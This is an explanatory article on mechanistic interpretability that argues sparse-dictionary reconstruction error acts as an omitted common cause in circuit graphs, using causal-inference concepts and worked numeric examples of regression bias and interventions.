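# Dictionary reconstruction error as an omitted variable in circuit graphs

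## Sparse dictionaries, circuit graphs and the assumption of no missing common causes

A circuit graph is a diagram of how some parts of a neural network affect others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field of explaining a network's computations in terms people can follow, draw these graphs to account for particular behaviours of language models, such as why a model wrote "are" instead of "is" or refused a request. The parts in the diagram are often features that a separate network has learned to extract from the model's internal state, rather than the model's own units. In practice, the features never add up to the whole state, and researchers call the remainder the reconstruction error. This error feeds into the rest of the model's computation, just as the features do.

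A similar problem arises in statistics when an analyst explains one quantity by several others but leaves out something that influences more than one of them. The analyst can then draw wrong conclusions about the quantities that remain. Statisticians call the missing quantity an omitted variable. We need a few definitions from both fields to ask whether reconstruction error is one.

### Features and what they leave over

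A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers, called activations, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a token's running list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The additions come from attention, which moves information between token positions, and from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

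The individual coordinates of these lists, called neurons, often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely reason: a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons.

A concept smeared over many neurons can still correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A feature is such a direction, learned from data, together with an activation value on each token that records how strongly it is present there. A dictionary is a learned set of features whose sparse weighted sum approximates an activation vector, where "sparse" means that nearly all the weights are zero on any one token. One common way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes an activation as a few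 active features and decodes them back into an approximation of it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with 64 features for each dimension of the activations, and wrote the decomposition as an equation:

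x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + b + ε

Here x is the activation vector, each v is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's activation value on the token, b is a constant bias and ε is the reconstruction error. The equation holds exactly on every token because ε is defined as the difference between x and its reconstruction from the other terms.

Training does not drive ε to zero because the objective also penalises feature activations. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the objective as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction, z is the list of feature activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero and plenty of features, the SAE could copy its input, which would eliminate the error but explain nothing. Some error results from keeping only a few features active at a time. A dictionary is also finite, so when the model represents a concept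 that has no feature of its own, either a combination of other features approximates it or it remains in ε.

Reconstruction error is usually measured as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the activations' total squared deviation from their mean. Suppose an activation with only one coordinate has the values 2 and 6 on two tokens. The mean is 4, so the squared deviations add up to 4 + 4 = 8. If the dictionary reconstructs the values as 3 and 5, the squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and the FVU is 2/8, or 0.25. A dictionary that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compute the same quantity as 1 − R², where R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. For the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the FVU was between 1% and 15%. FVU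 measures only the size of the error in the activations, and an error that accounts for a small share of the variance could still have a large effect on the model's output.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input, so its features describe the model's activations at one point. A transcoder is a dictionary that reads an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A transcoder's reconstruction error is the true MLP output minus the predicted output, so it represents computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

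Reconstruction error is also called "dark matter", though the phrase seems to have first meant something else. Its earliest use in interpretability appears to be a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024). Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features, some of which corresponded to neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about street intersections in the city and had information about small coffee shops. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, which implied at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare for the dictionary to pick up. He called these rare features dark matter in the older astronomical sense of matter that nobody could observe directly but whose influence was visible.

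Three months later, Engels and colleagues used "dark matter" to mean the error itself, the unexplained variance in activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used it only for rare concepts, and Ameisen and colleagues apply it to the mechanisms their transcoders leave unobserved. These meanings overlap, since a concept without a feature ends up at least partly in the error. But the error also includes mistakes about features the dictionary does have, such as when the SAE finds the right feature but sets its activation too low.

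### What a circuit graph claims

Once every activation is written as a sum, a researcher can treat the terms as if they were the model's own variables, as Marks and colleagues do. The nodes of their graph are feature activations at particular token positions, along with the reconstruction errors, which they call error nodes. An arrow from one node to another is a claim that changing the first changes the second. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which follows the same method, explicitly states that each edge represents a cause-effect relationship.

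An attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each edge's value by multiplying the source feature's activation by the weight that connects it to the target. The values of the edges into a feature add up to that feature's total input. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have collaborated to replicate and extend the approach, and the website Neuronpedia presents their work.

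The word "cause" has a clearer meaning here than in most sciences. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book on inferring causes from data, take some of their first examples from digital logic. Current flows out of an "and" gate only if it flows in along both input wires, so each input is a cause of the output, and almost everyone who sees the wiring will agree. A transformer is the same sort of object on a much larger scale. Each number it computes is a known function of earlier numbers, and anyone who has the weights can change one of these numbers directly.

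Such a change is an intervention. The notation do(X = x) means: set X to the value x by hand, whatever its usual causes would have made it, and let everything that depends on X recompute. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the model reads "The teacher", and the score of interest is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". The researcher runs the model on "The teacher" but overwrites one node, a, with the value it takes on "The teachers". The effect of the node is then

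score("The teacher", with do(a = its value on "The teachers")) − score("The teacher")

and a large difference means that the node has a lot to do with the model's choice of verb.

An intervention on *a* isolates the effect of *a* only if it changes no other variable directly. Scheines gives an example of this failing in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*. Suppose someone wants to know whether athletic performance affects confidence, and lowers performance with a drug that blocks the uptake of nutrients in the muscles. If the drug also acts on the brain and lowers confidence by itself, the experiment is of little help, because it changed both variables directly. Scheines calls this an intervention with a "fat hand".

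If a clean intervention sets one variable in a causal graph, only variables downstream of it can change. The graph therefore gives a prediction for every variable, and leaving out an arrow is as much a claim as drawing one.

### Common causes, measured and missing

A causal graph can leave out many variables and still be correct. In Scheines's running example, smoking stains people's fingers yellow and also causes lung cancer, so the graph has an arrow from smoking to stains and another from smoking to cancer. It leaves out asbestos, which is another cause of cancer, and the damage smoke does to the cilia, the tiny hairs lining the airways, which may be one of the steps by which smoking leads to cancer.

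Cilia damage would be a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. If a graph omits it, the arrow from smoking to cancer is still correct, only less detailed. Smoking itself is a confounder of stains and cancer, meaning a common cause of both. A confounder makes two variables vary together even when neither affects the other, and when one does affect the other, it distorts the apparent size of the effect. If the graph omits smoking, the data still show that people with yellow fingers get cancer more often, which could lead someone to draw an arrow from fingers to cancer even though scrubbing the fingers protects nobody. Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on which pair of variables is being considered, so one variable can be both. If some gene disposed people to smoke, smoking would be a mediator between the gene and cancer while remaining a confounder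 of stains and cancer.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no confounder of this kind is missing. Spirtes and colleagues define a set of variables as causally sufficient for a population if every common cause of two or more variables in the set is either in the set or has the same value for every member of the population. A common cause that never varies can be left out because it cannot make other variables vary together. For a language model, the population is presumably the prompts under study, so the same set of features might be sufficient for a narrow batch of prompts but not for a broad one.

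*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) has a small graph on which to try the definition:

X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ → X₄ → X₅

The set {X₁, X₂, X₄} is not sufficient because it omits X₃, which causes both X₂ and X₄. Adding X₃ makes the set sufficient, even though X₅ is still missing. Sufficiency therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes.

Taken literally, the condition is stricter than necessary. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough to include the closest common causes, meaning those that reach the two variables along paths with no other variable in common. This relaxation is important for transformers because the prompt is a common cause of practically everything inside them. A graph does not have to show the prompt as a common cause of every pair of late features, provided that it includes the variables through which the prompt affects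 them.

Under the main rule connecting causal graphs to data, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its immediate causes are known. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states this rule only for sets of variables with no hidden common causes.

The smallest example of bias from a missing common cause has three variables. An unmeasured variable L causes both Y and Z, and neither Y nor Z affects the other. Let L be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y and Z each equal L plus independent noise of variance 1. The covariance of Y and Z is then 1 and the variance of Y is 2, so the best linear prediction of Z rises by 0.5 for each unit of Y. Yet the intervention do(Y = 10) does not change Z. If Y had an effect of size β on Z, the regression slope would be β + 0.5, so an effect of −0.5 would produce a slope of zero.

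Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, use this case to show what a search algorithm would output. Constraint-based algorithms start with an edge between every pair of variables and delete an edge whenever a test finds the two variables independent, either outright or conditional on other variables. Y and Z are dependent, and no measured third variable accounts for the dependence, so an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency, such as PC, keeps an undirected edge between them. A user would read this edge as meaning that one variable causes the other and that the data cannot determine which, when in fact neither causes the other.

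FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for missing common causes. It outputs a graph in which each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means that the data do not determine whether that end should be an arrowhead or a tail. For Y and Z alone, FCI puts a circle at both ends of the edge, so Y may cause Z, Z may cause Y, or something unmeasured may cause both.

Without causal sufficiency, the same data support fewer causal conclusions, as Scheines shows in a slightly larger case. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other, every other pairing among X₁, X₂ and X₃ is dependent, and no two effects cancel out. With causal sufficiency, exactly one graph fits, in which X₁ and X₂ each cause X₃. Without it, he draws ten graphs with hidden causes in various places, and adds that even ten is too few, since each hidden cause might stand for several. In all ten, X₃ causes neither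 of the others, but we can no longer tell whether X₁ causes X₃. With a fourth variable and the right pattern of independences, a definite causal conclusion becomes possible again. Scheines, who co-authored the book that defines causal sufficiency, thinks the assumption "rarely seems reasonable".

He was writing about passively collected data. Interpretability researchers are in a much better position because they seldom need to infer a circuit from correlations. They can intervene on the model, or use its gradients to estimate what an intervention would do, and an ideal intervention on Y removes L's influence on Y. Researchers can also compute the reconstruction error exactly on every token, whereas an epidemiologist has no values for an unmeasured gene.

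A dictionary's features are variables that researchers choose indirectly, through a training objective and a dictionary size, and they always leave some reconstruction error. The model's later layers receive the whole activation, including this error. If several later features respond to the same error, it is a common cause missing from the chosen variables.

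## Deciding whether reconstruction error is a missing common cause

### One error reaches many later features

Suppose a researcher has one SAE for a model's activations at layer 8 and another for layer 9. Each layer-9 feature has an encoder direction w, and the SAE computes the feature's activation from the dot product of w with the layer-9 activation vector. Because the residual stream carries the layer-8 activation x forward, x itself contributes w·x to that dot product. Writing x as features plus error gives

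w·x = f₁(w·v₁) + … + fₘ(w·vₘ) + w·b + w·ε

The last term is the contribution of the layer-8 reconstruction error, and it vanishes only when ε is at right angles to w.

That cannot happen for every feature at once. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 32,768 features for GPT-2 small's activations, which have 768 coordinates. If every set of 768 encoder directions is linearly independent, which is a mild assumption, a nonzero vector can be at right angles to at most 767 encoder directions. Any nonzero ε therefore changes the dot products of at least 32,001 features at the next layer. Most of those features stay at zero regardless, because only a few are active on any token, and many of the changes are presumably tiny. Still, ε would affect exactly one active feature only by coincidence. The attention and MLP blocks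 also take ε as input, which gives it more ways to affect later features.

The named features of two successive layers are not causally sufficient, because the reconstruction error ε affects many of the layer-9 features and is outside the set. Requiring only that the set include the closest common causes does not solve this, because the layer-8 activation is the closest common cause of the layer-9 features, and the layer-8 features make up only part of it.

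Yin and colleagues appear to be the first to say this explicitly about circuits. They wrote that causal sufficiency "holds only approximately" in a transformer because the residual stream carries the contributions of earlier layers past the components in the graph, and because the reconstruction error adds variation that the features do not capture. They list this as a limitation of their method but do not estimate how much bias it causes. The counting argument above is elementary linear algebra and does not come from their paper.

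The same argument appears in a related field, about a different kind of graph. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE features to adjust for confounders in a text, such as the content of a bill, when estimating a real-world effect. It warns that any confounding the features don't encode will bias the estimate.

According to *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of causal discovery, an analyst cannot use a directed acyclic graph (one whose arrows form no loops) over the observed variables alone if those variables are insufficient. One common remedy is to add a double-headed arrow between two variables to mark an association due to something outside the graph. Circuit graphs made only of features have no such arrows.

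### Independent and dependent noise

Structural causal models offer another way to put the question. Such a model has one equation for each variable:

Xᵢ = gᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The parents are the variables with arrows into Xᵢ, and the noise term Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. These models assume that all the noise terms are independent. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) justifies this with Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. Dependent noise terms would therefore point to a cause missing from the model. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* treats independent noise and causal sufficiency as equivalent, and *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) notes that researchers customarily represent dependent noise by adding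 a hidden confounder to the graph.

In the smoking example, the noise term for stained fingers might include how often someone washes their hands, and the noise term for cancer might include asbestos exposure. These are presumably close to independent. If the analyst drops smoking from the graph, its influence moves into both noise terms and makes them dependent.

A neural network has no noise of its own. Yin and colleagues observe that a prompt produces identical activations each time the model runs on it, so the activations vary only when the prompt does.

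A graph that contains only features omits the reconstruction error ε, so the equation for each layer-9 feature has a noise term that includes w·ε, where w is the feature's encoder direction. This term varies from prompt to prompt. For two features with encoder directions w₁ and w₂, the covariance of w₁·ε and w₂·ε is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of ε. The two can be independent only if this covariance is zero, and the usual SAE objective has no term that pushes it toward zero.

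The errors at successive layers also depend on each other, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Suppose a prompt mentions a San Francisco coffee shop, and neither the layer-8 nor the layer-9 dictionary has a feature for it. Once an early layer has written information about the coffee shop into the residual stream, part of it will end up in both errors. The shared prompt alone would not guarantee this dependence, since two functions of the same variable can be independent. For example, the two digits of a random number between 00 and 99 are both functions of the number, yet they are independent of each other.

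Errors can depend on features too. The penalty on feature activations tends to make an SAE's activations too low, an effect known as shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is 3 and the SAE assigns it an activation of 2, the missing 1 goes into the error, in the feature's direction. The error then rises and falls with the feature. In experiments with small networks, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that SAEs with this penalty did worse than SAEs that instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and attributes the difference to shrinkage.

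Engels and colleagues found evidence that the error is systematic. From the activation vector, they could linearly predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length (norm). Some of this would be possible even if the error were independent of the features, because the activation includes the error. But they also found that larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. These contexts are probably difficult for the dictionaries at every layer too, though they did not show this. If so, the errors at different layers will be large on the same tokens, which would make them dependent even if their directions were unrelated.

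### How the omission distorts an edge

A model with four numbers is enough to see the size of the problem. Let f be a feature and e the reconstruction error at the same layer. Let A be a feature at a later layer, and B a feature at a layer later still:

A = 2f + 3e

B = A + 4e

This example assumes that f and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficients are invented for illustration. Raising A by 1 while keeping e fixed raises B by 1, so the true effect of A on B is 1.

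Suppose a researcher records A and B on many prompts and fits a line that predicts B from A. The slope is their covariance divided by the variance of A. The variance of A is 2² + 3² = 13. The covariance of A with e is 3, so the covariance of A with B is 13 + 4 × 3 = 25. The slope is therefore 25/13, or about 1.92, nearly twice the true effect.

The omitted-variable-bias formula explains the difference. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, derives it by comparing two regressions. The long regression predicts B from both A and e, with coefficients β and γ:

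B = βA + γe + r

The short regression leaves e out. To see what happens to its slope, we also regress the omitted variable on the one that remains:

e = δA + s

Here r and s are what the two regressions leave unexplained. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

B = (β + γδ)A + (γs + r)

Least squares leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the predictors, so both s and r are uncorrelated with A. The last line is therefore the short regression, with slope β + γδ. The bias is γδ, the effect of the omitted variable on the outcome multiplied by the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the cause. In the example, β is 1, γ is 4 and δ is 3/13, so the short slope is 1 + 12/13 = 25/13.

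The bias disappears if e has no direct effect on B or is uncorrelated with A. Otherwise, its size depends partly on the variance of e. If that variance were 0.1 instead of 1, the slope would be 1 + 1.2/4.9, or about 1.24. With a variance of 0.01, it would be about 1.03. A better dictionary therefore reduces the bias, but the bias also depends on γ and can be large even when the error is small.

The omission can also create an edge or reverse its sign. If B were 4e, A would have no effect on it, but the slope would be 12/13. If B were A − 5e, the true effect would still be 1, but the slope would be −2/13. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives a medical example of such a reversal. In pooled data, patients on higher doses of insulin can have higher blood sugar, because the type of diabetes affects both the dose and the response. Within each type, patients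 on higher doses have lower blood sugar.

A natural response is to add more features to the regression. In the example, that makes matters worse. If the researcher predicts B from both A and f, the best fit is

B = (7/3)A − (8/3)f

This equation holds exactly on every prompt, since both sides equal 2f + 7e, but a perfect fit does not rule out a missing common cause. The equation puts the effect of A at 2.33, when the true effect is 1. It also gives f a large negative coefficient, even though raising f by 1 raises B by 2, all through A.

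This happens because f accounts for 4 of A's 13 units of variance. Among prompts with the same f, A varies only because e does, so the regression cannot separate the effects of A and e. *Long Story Short* (2021), a paper on this bias in machine learning, describes the general pattern. Measured variables limit the bias when they explain more of the outcome, but they inflate it when they explain more of the cause, because less of the cause's variation is left for estimating its effect. Adding features to a regression is only sure to reduce the bias if they capture part of the reconstruction error.

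Yin and colleagues draw circuit graphs by regression with CircuitLasso, which needs no interventions and is therefore fast enough for large dictionaries. They ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each sentence. They then predicted each layer's features from those of the previous layer, without including reconstruction error as a predictor. A penalty sets small coefficients to zero, and each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge.

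A regression can give an effect more weight than a cause. *Learning Functional Causal Models with Generative Neural Networks* (Goudet, Kalainathan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The best regression for Y gives Z twice the weight of X because Z predicts Y better. CircuitLasso cannot make this mistake across layers because a transformer's layers have a known order, and the method never uses a later layer to predict an earlier one. Layer order rules out the later feature causing the earlier one, but the two could still share a missing common cause.

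Yin and colleagues do not rely on theorems that require causal sufficiency or independent noise, and they warn against reading edge weights as exact causal effects. They argue that the graph is a conservative map of the strongest dependencies, since the penalty removes weak ones whether they come from omitted parents or from small real effects. But an omitted parent can also produce a strong dependency. When B was simply 4e, the false edge from A had a weight of 0.92, close to the weight of 1 that the real edge should have.

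They describe one edge in their GPT-2 graph as spurious. The edge connects a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They think the two concepts probably occur together often in the training data. This explanation already involves a common cause, since something about the sentence activates both features. Reconstruction error may or may not have contributed.

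The strongest evidence for CircuitLasso comes from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. On 17 tasks, CircuitLasso's regression graphs differed from the true circuits by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method tested, though CircuitLasso added slightly fewer false edges. So regression can work well inside a transformer. But these tests used the models' own components rather than a dictionary, so there was no reconstruction error to omit.

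### Recorded but unlabelled

A strong objection to treating reconstruction error like an epidemiologist's unmeasured gene is that the error can be observed. Nobody can say what it represents, but researchers can record its exact value and intervene on the network at will.

All of this is true, but it does not make a set of features sufficient. Measuring a common cause does not stop it from being one, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* notes that confounders "may or may not be known or observed". The objection does show that interpretability researchers have remedies that epidemiologists lack, but how well those remedies work depends on how the researcher draws the edges.

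Interventions avoid the bias. Under do(A = a), B in the example becomes a + 4e, so raising a by 1 raises B by 1 on every prompt, whatever e is. Activation patching intervenes in this way by overwriting a node with its value from another prompt.

Gradients also avoid confounding. The derivative of B with respect to A, holding e constant, is 1. Calculating it requires only the model's weights and its activations on one prompt, with no fitting across prompts, so a correlation between A and e can't affect it. In a nonlinear model, a gradient can still poorly predict the effect of a large change, for reasons other than confounding.

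The intervention must leave the error unchanged. If a researcher edits f and then replaces the layer's whole activation vector with the dictionary's reconstruction, this also sets e to zero, so A loses 3e and B loses 7e in addition to any effect of f. This is a fat-hand intervention, like the drug that acts on both muscles and brain. Adding the recorded error back to the edited reconstruction fixes this.

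*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, sorts evidence into three grades, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It illustrates the grades with a model that refuses some requests.

- **Association:** some activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be read off from that layer.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that they affect refusal under the conditions of the test.
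- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, a given change would have made it refuse.

Evidence of one grade does not support a claim of a higher grade. If activations at some layer predict refusal, they may cause it, or an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases. An edge based on co-activation or regression is evidence of association, while a patching experiment is evidence of an intervention's effect. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

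*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures how far association and intervention can diverge for single features. In an excellent SAE, 9% of the features matched to true ones by correlation were causally inert, and in a degraded SAE as many as 77% were. Some inert features pointed in almost exactly the right direction. The paper attributes this to the geometry of superposition and to flaws in how dictionaries learn, so it is not evidence of confounding by the reconstruction error. It does show that a feature can match a true one almost perfectly by correlation and still have no causal effect.

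Since the researcher has recorded e, it may seem that regression edges need only one more predictor. Predicting B from A and e does give the correct coefficients, 1 and 4. But this works because f has no effect on B except through A, and a researcher who is still looking for the circuit would not know that. If f goes into the regression as well, the coefficients have no unique solution, because A is exactly 2f + 3e. All of these fit every prompt perfectly:

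| Coefficient of A | Coefficient of f | Coefficient of e | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | A affects B, and f acts only through A |
| 0 | 2 | 7 | A has no effect on B |
| 7/3 | −8/3 | 0 | The error has no effect on B except through A |

The first row is correct, but no amount of passive data would reveal this.

In any deterministic network, each activation is a function of the earlier state, so controlling for all of that state leaves no variation in A. This violates the condition statisticians call overlap, which requires otherwise similar cases to differ in the supposed cause. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* describes a similar tension, in which leaving information out of a representation risks bias, but sparser representations make overlap easier to achieve. An intervention restores overlap by giving A a value that this f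 and this e would never have produced.

Recording the error therefore allows a correct estimate of a regression edge from A to B only if the researcher already knows which earlier nodes affect B solely through A, which is what the circuit was meant to find out. Patching can measure the effect of A on B without that knowledge. Claiming that the circuit is complete requires more than this measurement, and a separate audit of interpretability papers, also titled *Position* (2026), lists completeness among the assumptions that researchers often leave unstated.

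### When the error is a mediator

So far, e has been independent of f. Now let e be the error at a layer between f and A, and suppose that it depends on f:

e = 0.5f + u

Here u is independent of f and has variance 1. This could happen if the dictionary at the middle layer captures some of what f does and leaves the rest in its error. The equation for A is still 2f + 3e, and substituting for e gives

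A = 3.5f + 3u

If a researcher raises f by 1 and lets the model recompute everything, A rises by 3.5, with 2 coming directly from f and 1.5 through the error e. But many circuit methods freeze the error, holding it at its original value while they change a feature. A then rises by only 2.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The frozen-error number is the effect of f that does not pass through the error, so it helps explain how much the named parts of the graph do by themselves. Predicting what the model will do when f changes requires 3.5.

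The gap can be larger. If B is still A + 4e, the total effect of f on B is 5.5, while the frozen-error prediction remains 2. If e were −(2/3)f + u, the two routes from f to A would cancel and changing f would have no effect on A, but the frozen-error prediction would still be 2. These coefficients are invented, so experiments are needed to measure how far such predictions miss in real models.

Predicting A from f alone gives f a coefficient of 3.5, and predicting it from f and e gives 2. The difference is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a product of two coefficients, as in the omitted-variable-bias formula. *Linear Model and Extensions* sets this as an exercise on the Baron–Kenny method, which social scientists use to split an effect into direct and indirect parts. When the researcher regressed B on A, the product was a bias to remove. Here it is a real part of f's effect on A, and controlling for e would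 remove it. The data cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in whether the omitted variable comes before or after the cause.

The same error can be both a mediator and a confounder. With e = 0.5f + u, the error mediates between f and A, but it also confounds A and B because it affects both. The variance of A is now 3.5² + 3² = 21.25, and its covariance with e is 3.5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4.75. The regression slope of B on A is 1 + 4 × 4.75/21.25, or about 1.89, although the true effect is still 1. A researcher who controls for the error estimates the edge from A to B correctly but understates the total effect of f on A.

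Shrinkage creates a third relationship. When an SAE assigns an activation of 2 to a feature whose true strength is 3, the true strength causes both the feature's activation and the error at that layer, and neither of these causes the other. "Changing the feature" is then ambiguous, because it could mean editing the SAE's activation while keeping the error, or changing the true strength, which would alter both.

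*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) discusses this kind of ambiguity for averages and other summary variables. Many detailed states can produce the same summary value and may have different consequences, so an instruction to set the summary to that value is incomplete. For example, suppose X₁ causes Y₁, Y₂ causes X₂, and an analyst studies only the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Someone who can act on X₁ finds that the X average affects the Y average, while someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ finds that the Y average affects the X average. A feature's activation f is also a summary, since many activation vectors share the same value of f but differ in their error e. A researcher who proposes setting f to 3 must therefore also specify what happens to e. Joshi and colleagues similarly require anyone making a counterfactual claim to specify which variables stay fixed.

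The error is therefore a confounder for only some pairs of features. In the first example, {A, B} and {f, A, B} are both insufficient, while {f, e, A, B} is sufficient. That last set remains sufficient when e depends on f, as long as the graph has an arrow from f to e.

The same approach would work for a whole transformer, though it would require a larger graph. Adding the layer-8 error to a graph accounts for its influence on later features, but the layer-8 features and the layer-8 error have common causes at layer 7, including the layer-7 error. The graph would therefore need error nodes at every layer, back to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the model's input), and arrows into those nodes. Attribution graphs usually have no arrows into error nodes, so they can show how an error affects later features but not how an earlier feature changed the error.

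## Measuring the reconstruction error and what it contains

The examples in the previous section used invented numbers, so they cannot show how much a real reconstruction error matters. The error might be noise that has little effect on later layers, in which case a graph could omit it with little loss of accuracy. Or it might contain information that the model uses but the dictionary has no features for. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by training larger dictionaries, by predicting the error from the activations, and by comparing its effect on the model with that of random noise.

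### Error that larger dictionaries leave behind

If the error consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each token. As the number of features n grew, the FVU fell along a power law, but the curve fitted substantially better with a constant added:

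FVU = A·n^(−α) + C

A, α and C all depend on k. With the fitted coefficients and 64 active features per token, α is about 0.19, so doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by only 12%. C is also about 0.19. At 16 million features, the first term falls to about 0.07, and C makes up roughly 70% of the remaining error. Allowing 128 active features instead of 64 lowers C only to about 0.18.

Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a constant, but they suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise. A dictionary reconstructs noise poorly because noise doesn't repeat. In 768 dimensions, halving the typical distance from a random point to the nearest stored point takes about 2⁷⁶⁸ times as many stored points, so the error would look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes. It can't be a strict limit, though, because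 an infinitely large SAE could have a feature for every possible direction and reconstruct everything with one active feature per token.

Curvature could produce a similar constant without any noise. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has a feature every 30 degrees but activates only one at a time. For a point at 15 degrees, halfway between two features, the best reconstruction scales one of them and leaves an error of length sin 15°, or about 0.26. This error is informative because its direction depends on which side of the feature the point lies on.

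In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested a geometric explanation of reconstruction error on all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The local shape of a layer's activations was a better predictor than the layer's depth of how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew. Because dimension and curvature vary together in a real model, they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could set each separately. On these surfaces, the number of dimensions governed how quickly error fell, and curvature governed how much remained at the largest dictionary size.

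Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a constant. At the handful of layers with more sizes, the estimated constants were larger where the activations had more dimensions and more curvature. The sample is small, but this pattern makes noise a less obvious explanation for Gao's constant, which came from one layer of one model.

### Predicting the error from the activation

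The constant also prompted Engels, Smith and Tegmark to study the error vector itself. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped about the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. Of the remaining activations, about 247,000, they used 150,000 to fit their regressions and the rest to test them.

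They first looked for a vector a such that a·x predicts the error's squared length from the activation x. A linear function cannot compute squared lengths in general, but it can for some sums of features. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 3 for v₁ and 4 for v₂. The squared length of their sum is then 0, 9, 16 or 25. If a = 3v₁ + 4v₂, then a·x gives exactly these values. The prediction should also work fairly well for many features that are nearly perpendicular and seldom active together, so if the error is made of such features missing from the dictionary, its squared length should be predictable from x.

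In most layers, the best linear prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, but it did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss on that token, were much less accurate, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

The next test was to fit a matrix M so that Mx, where x is the activation, predicts the whole error vector. This can work if the missing features occupy their own part of the activation space. For example, if the dictionary has no feature for a San Francisco coffee shop, and that feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, projecting x onto it recovers the missing term exactly. M explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and it explained less when the dictionary was larger or had more active features.

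The cosine similarity between Mx and x was about 0.5, which suggests that M was doing more than correcting shrinkage. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the true activations, but if M had only corrected for that, Mx would have pointed in nearly the same direction as x and the cosine similarity would have been close to 1.

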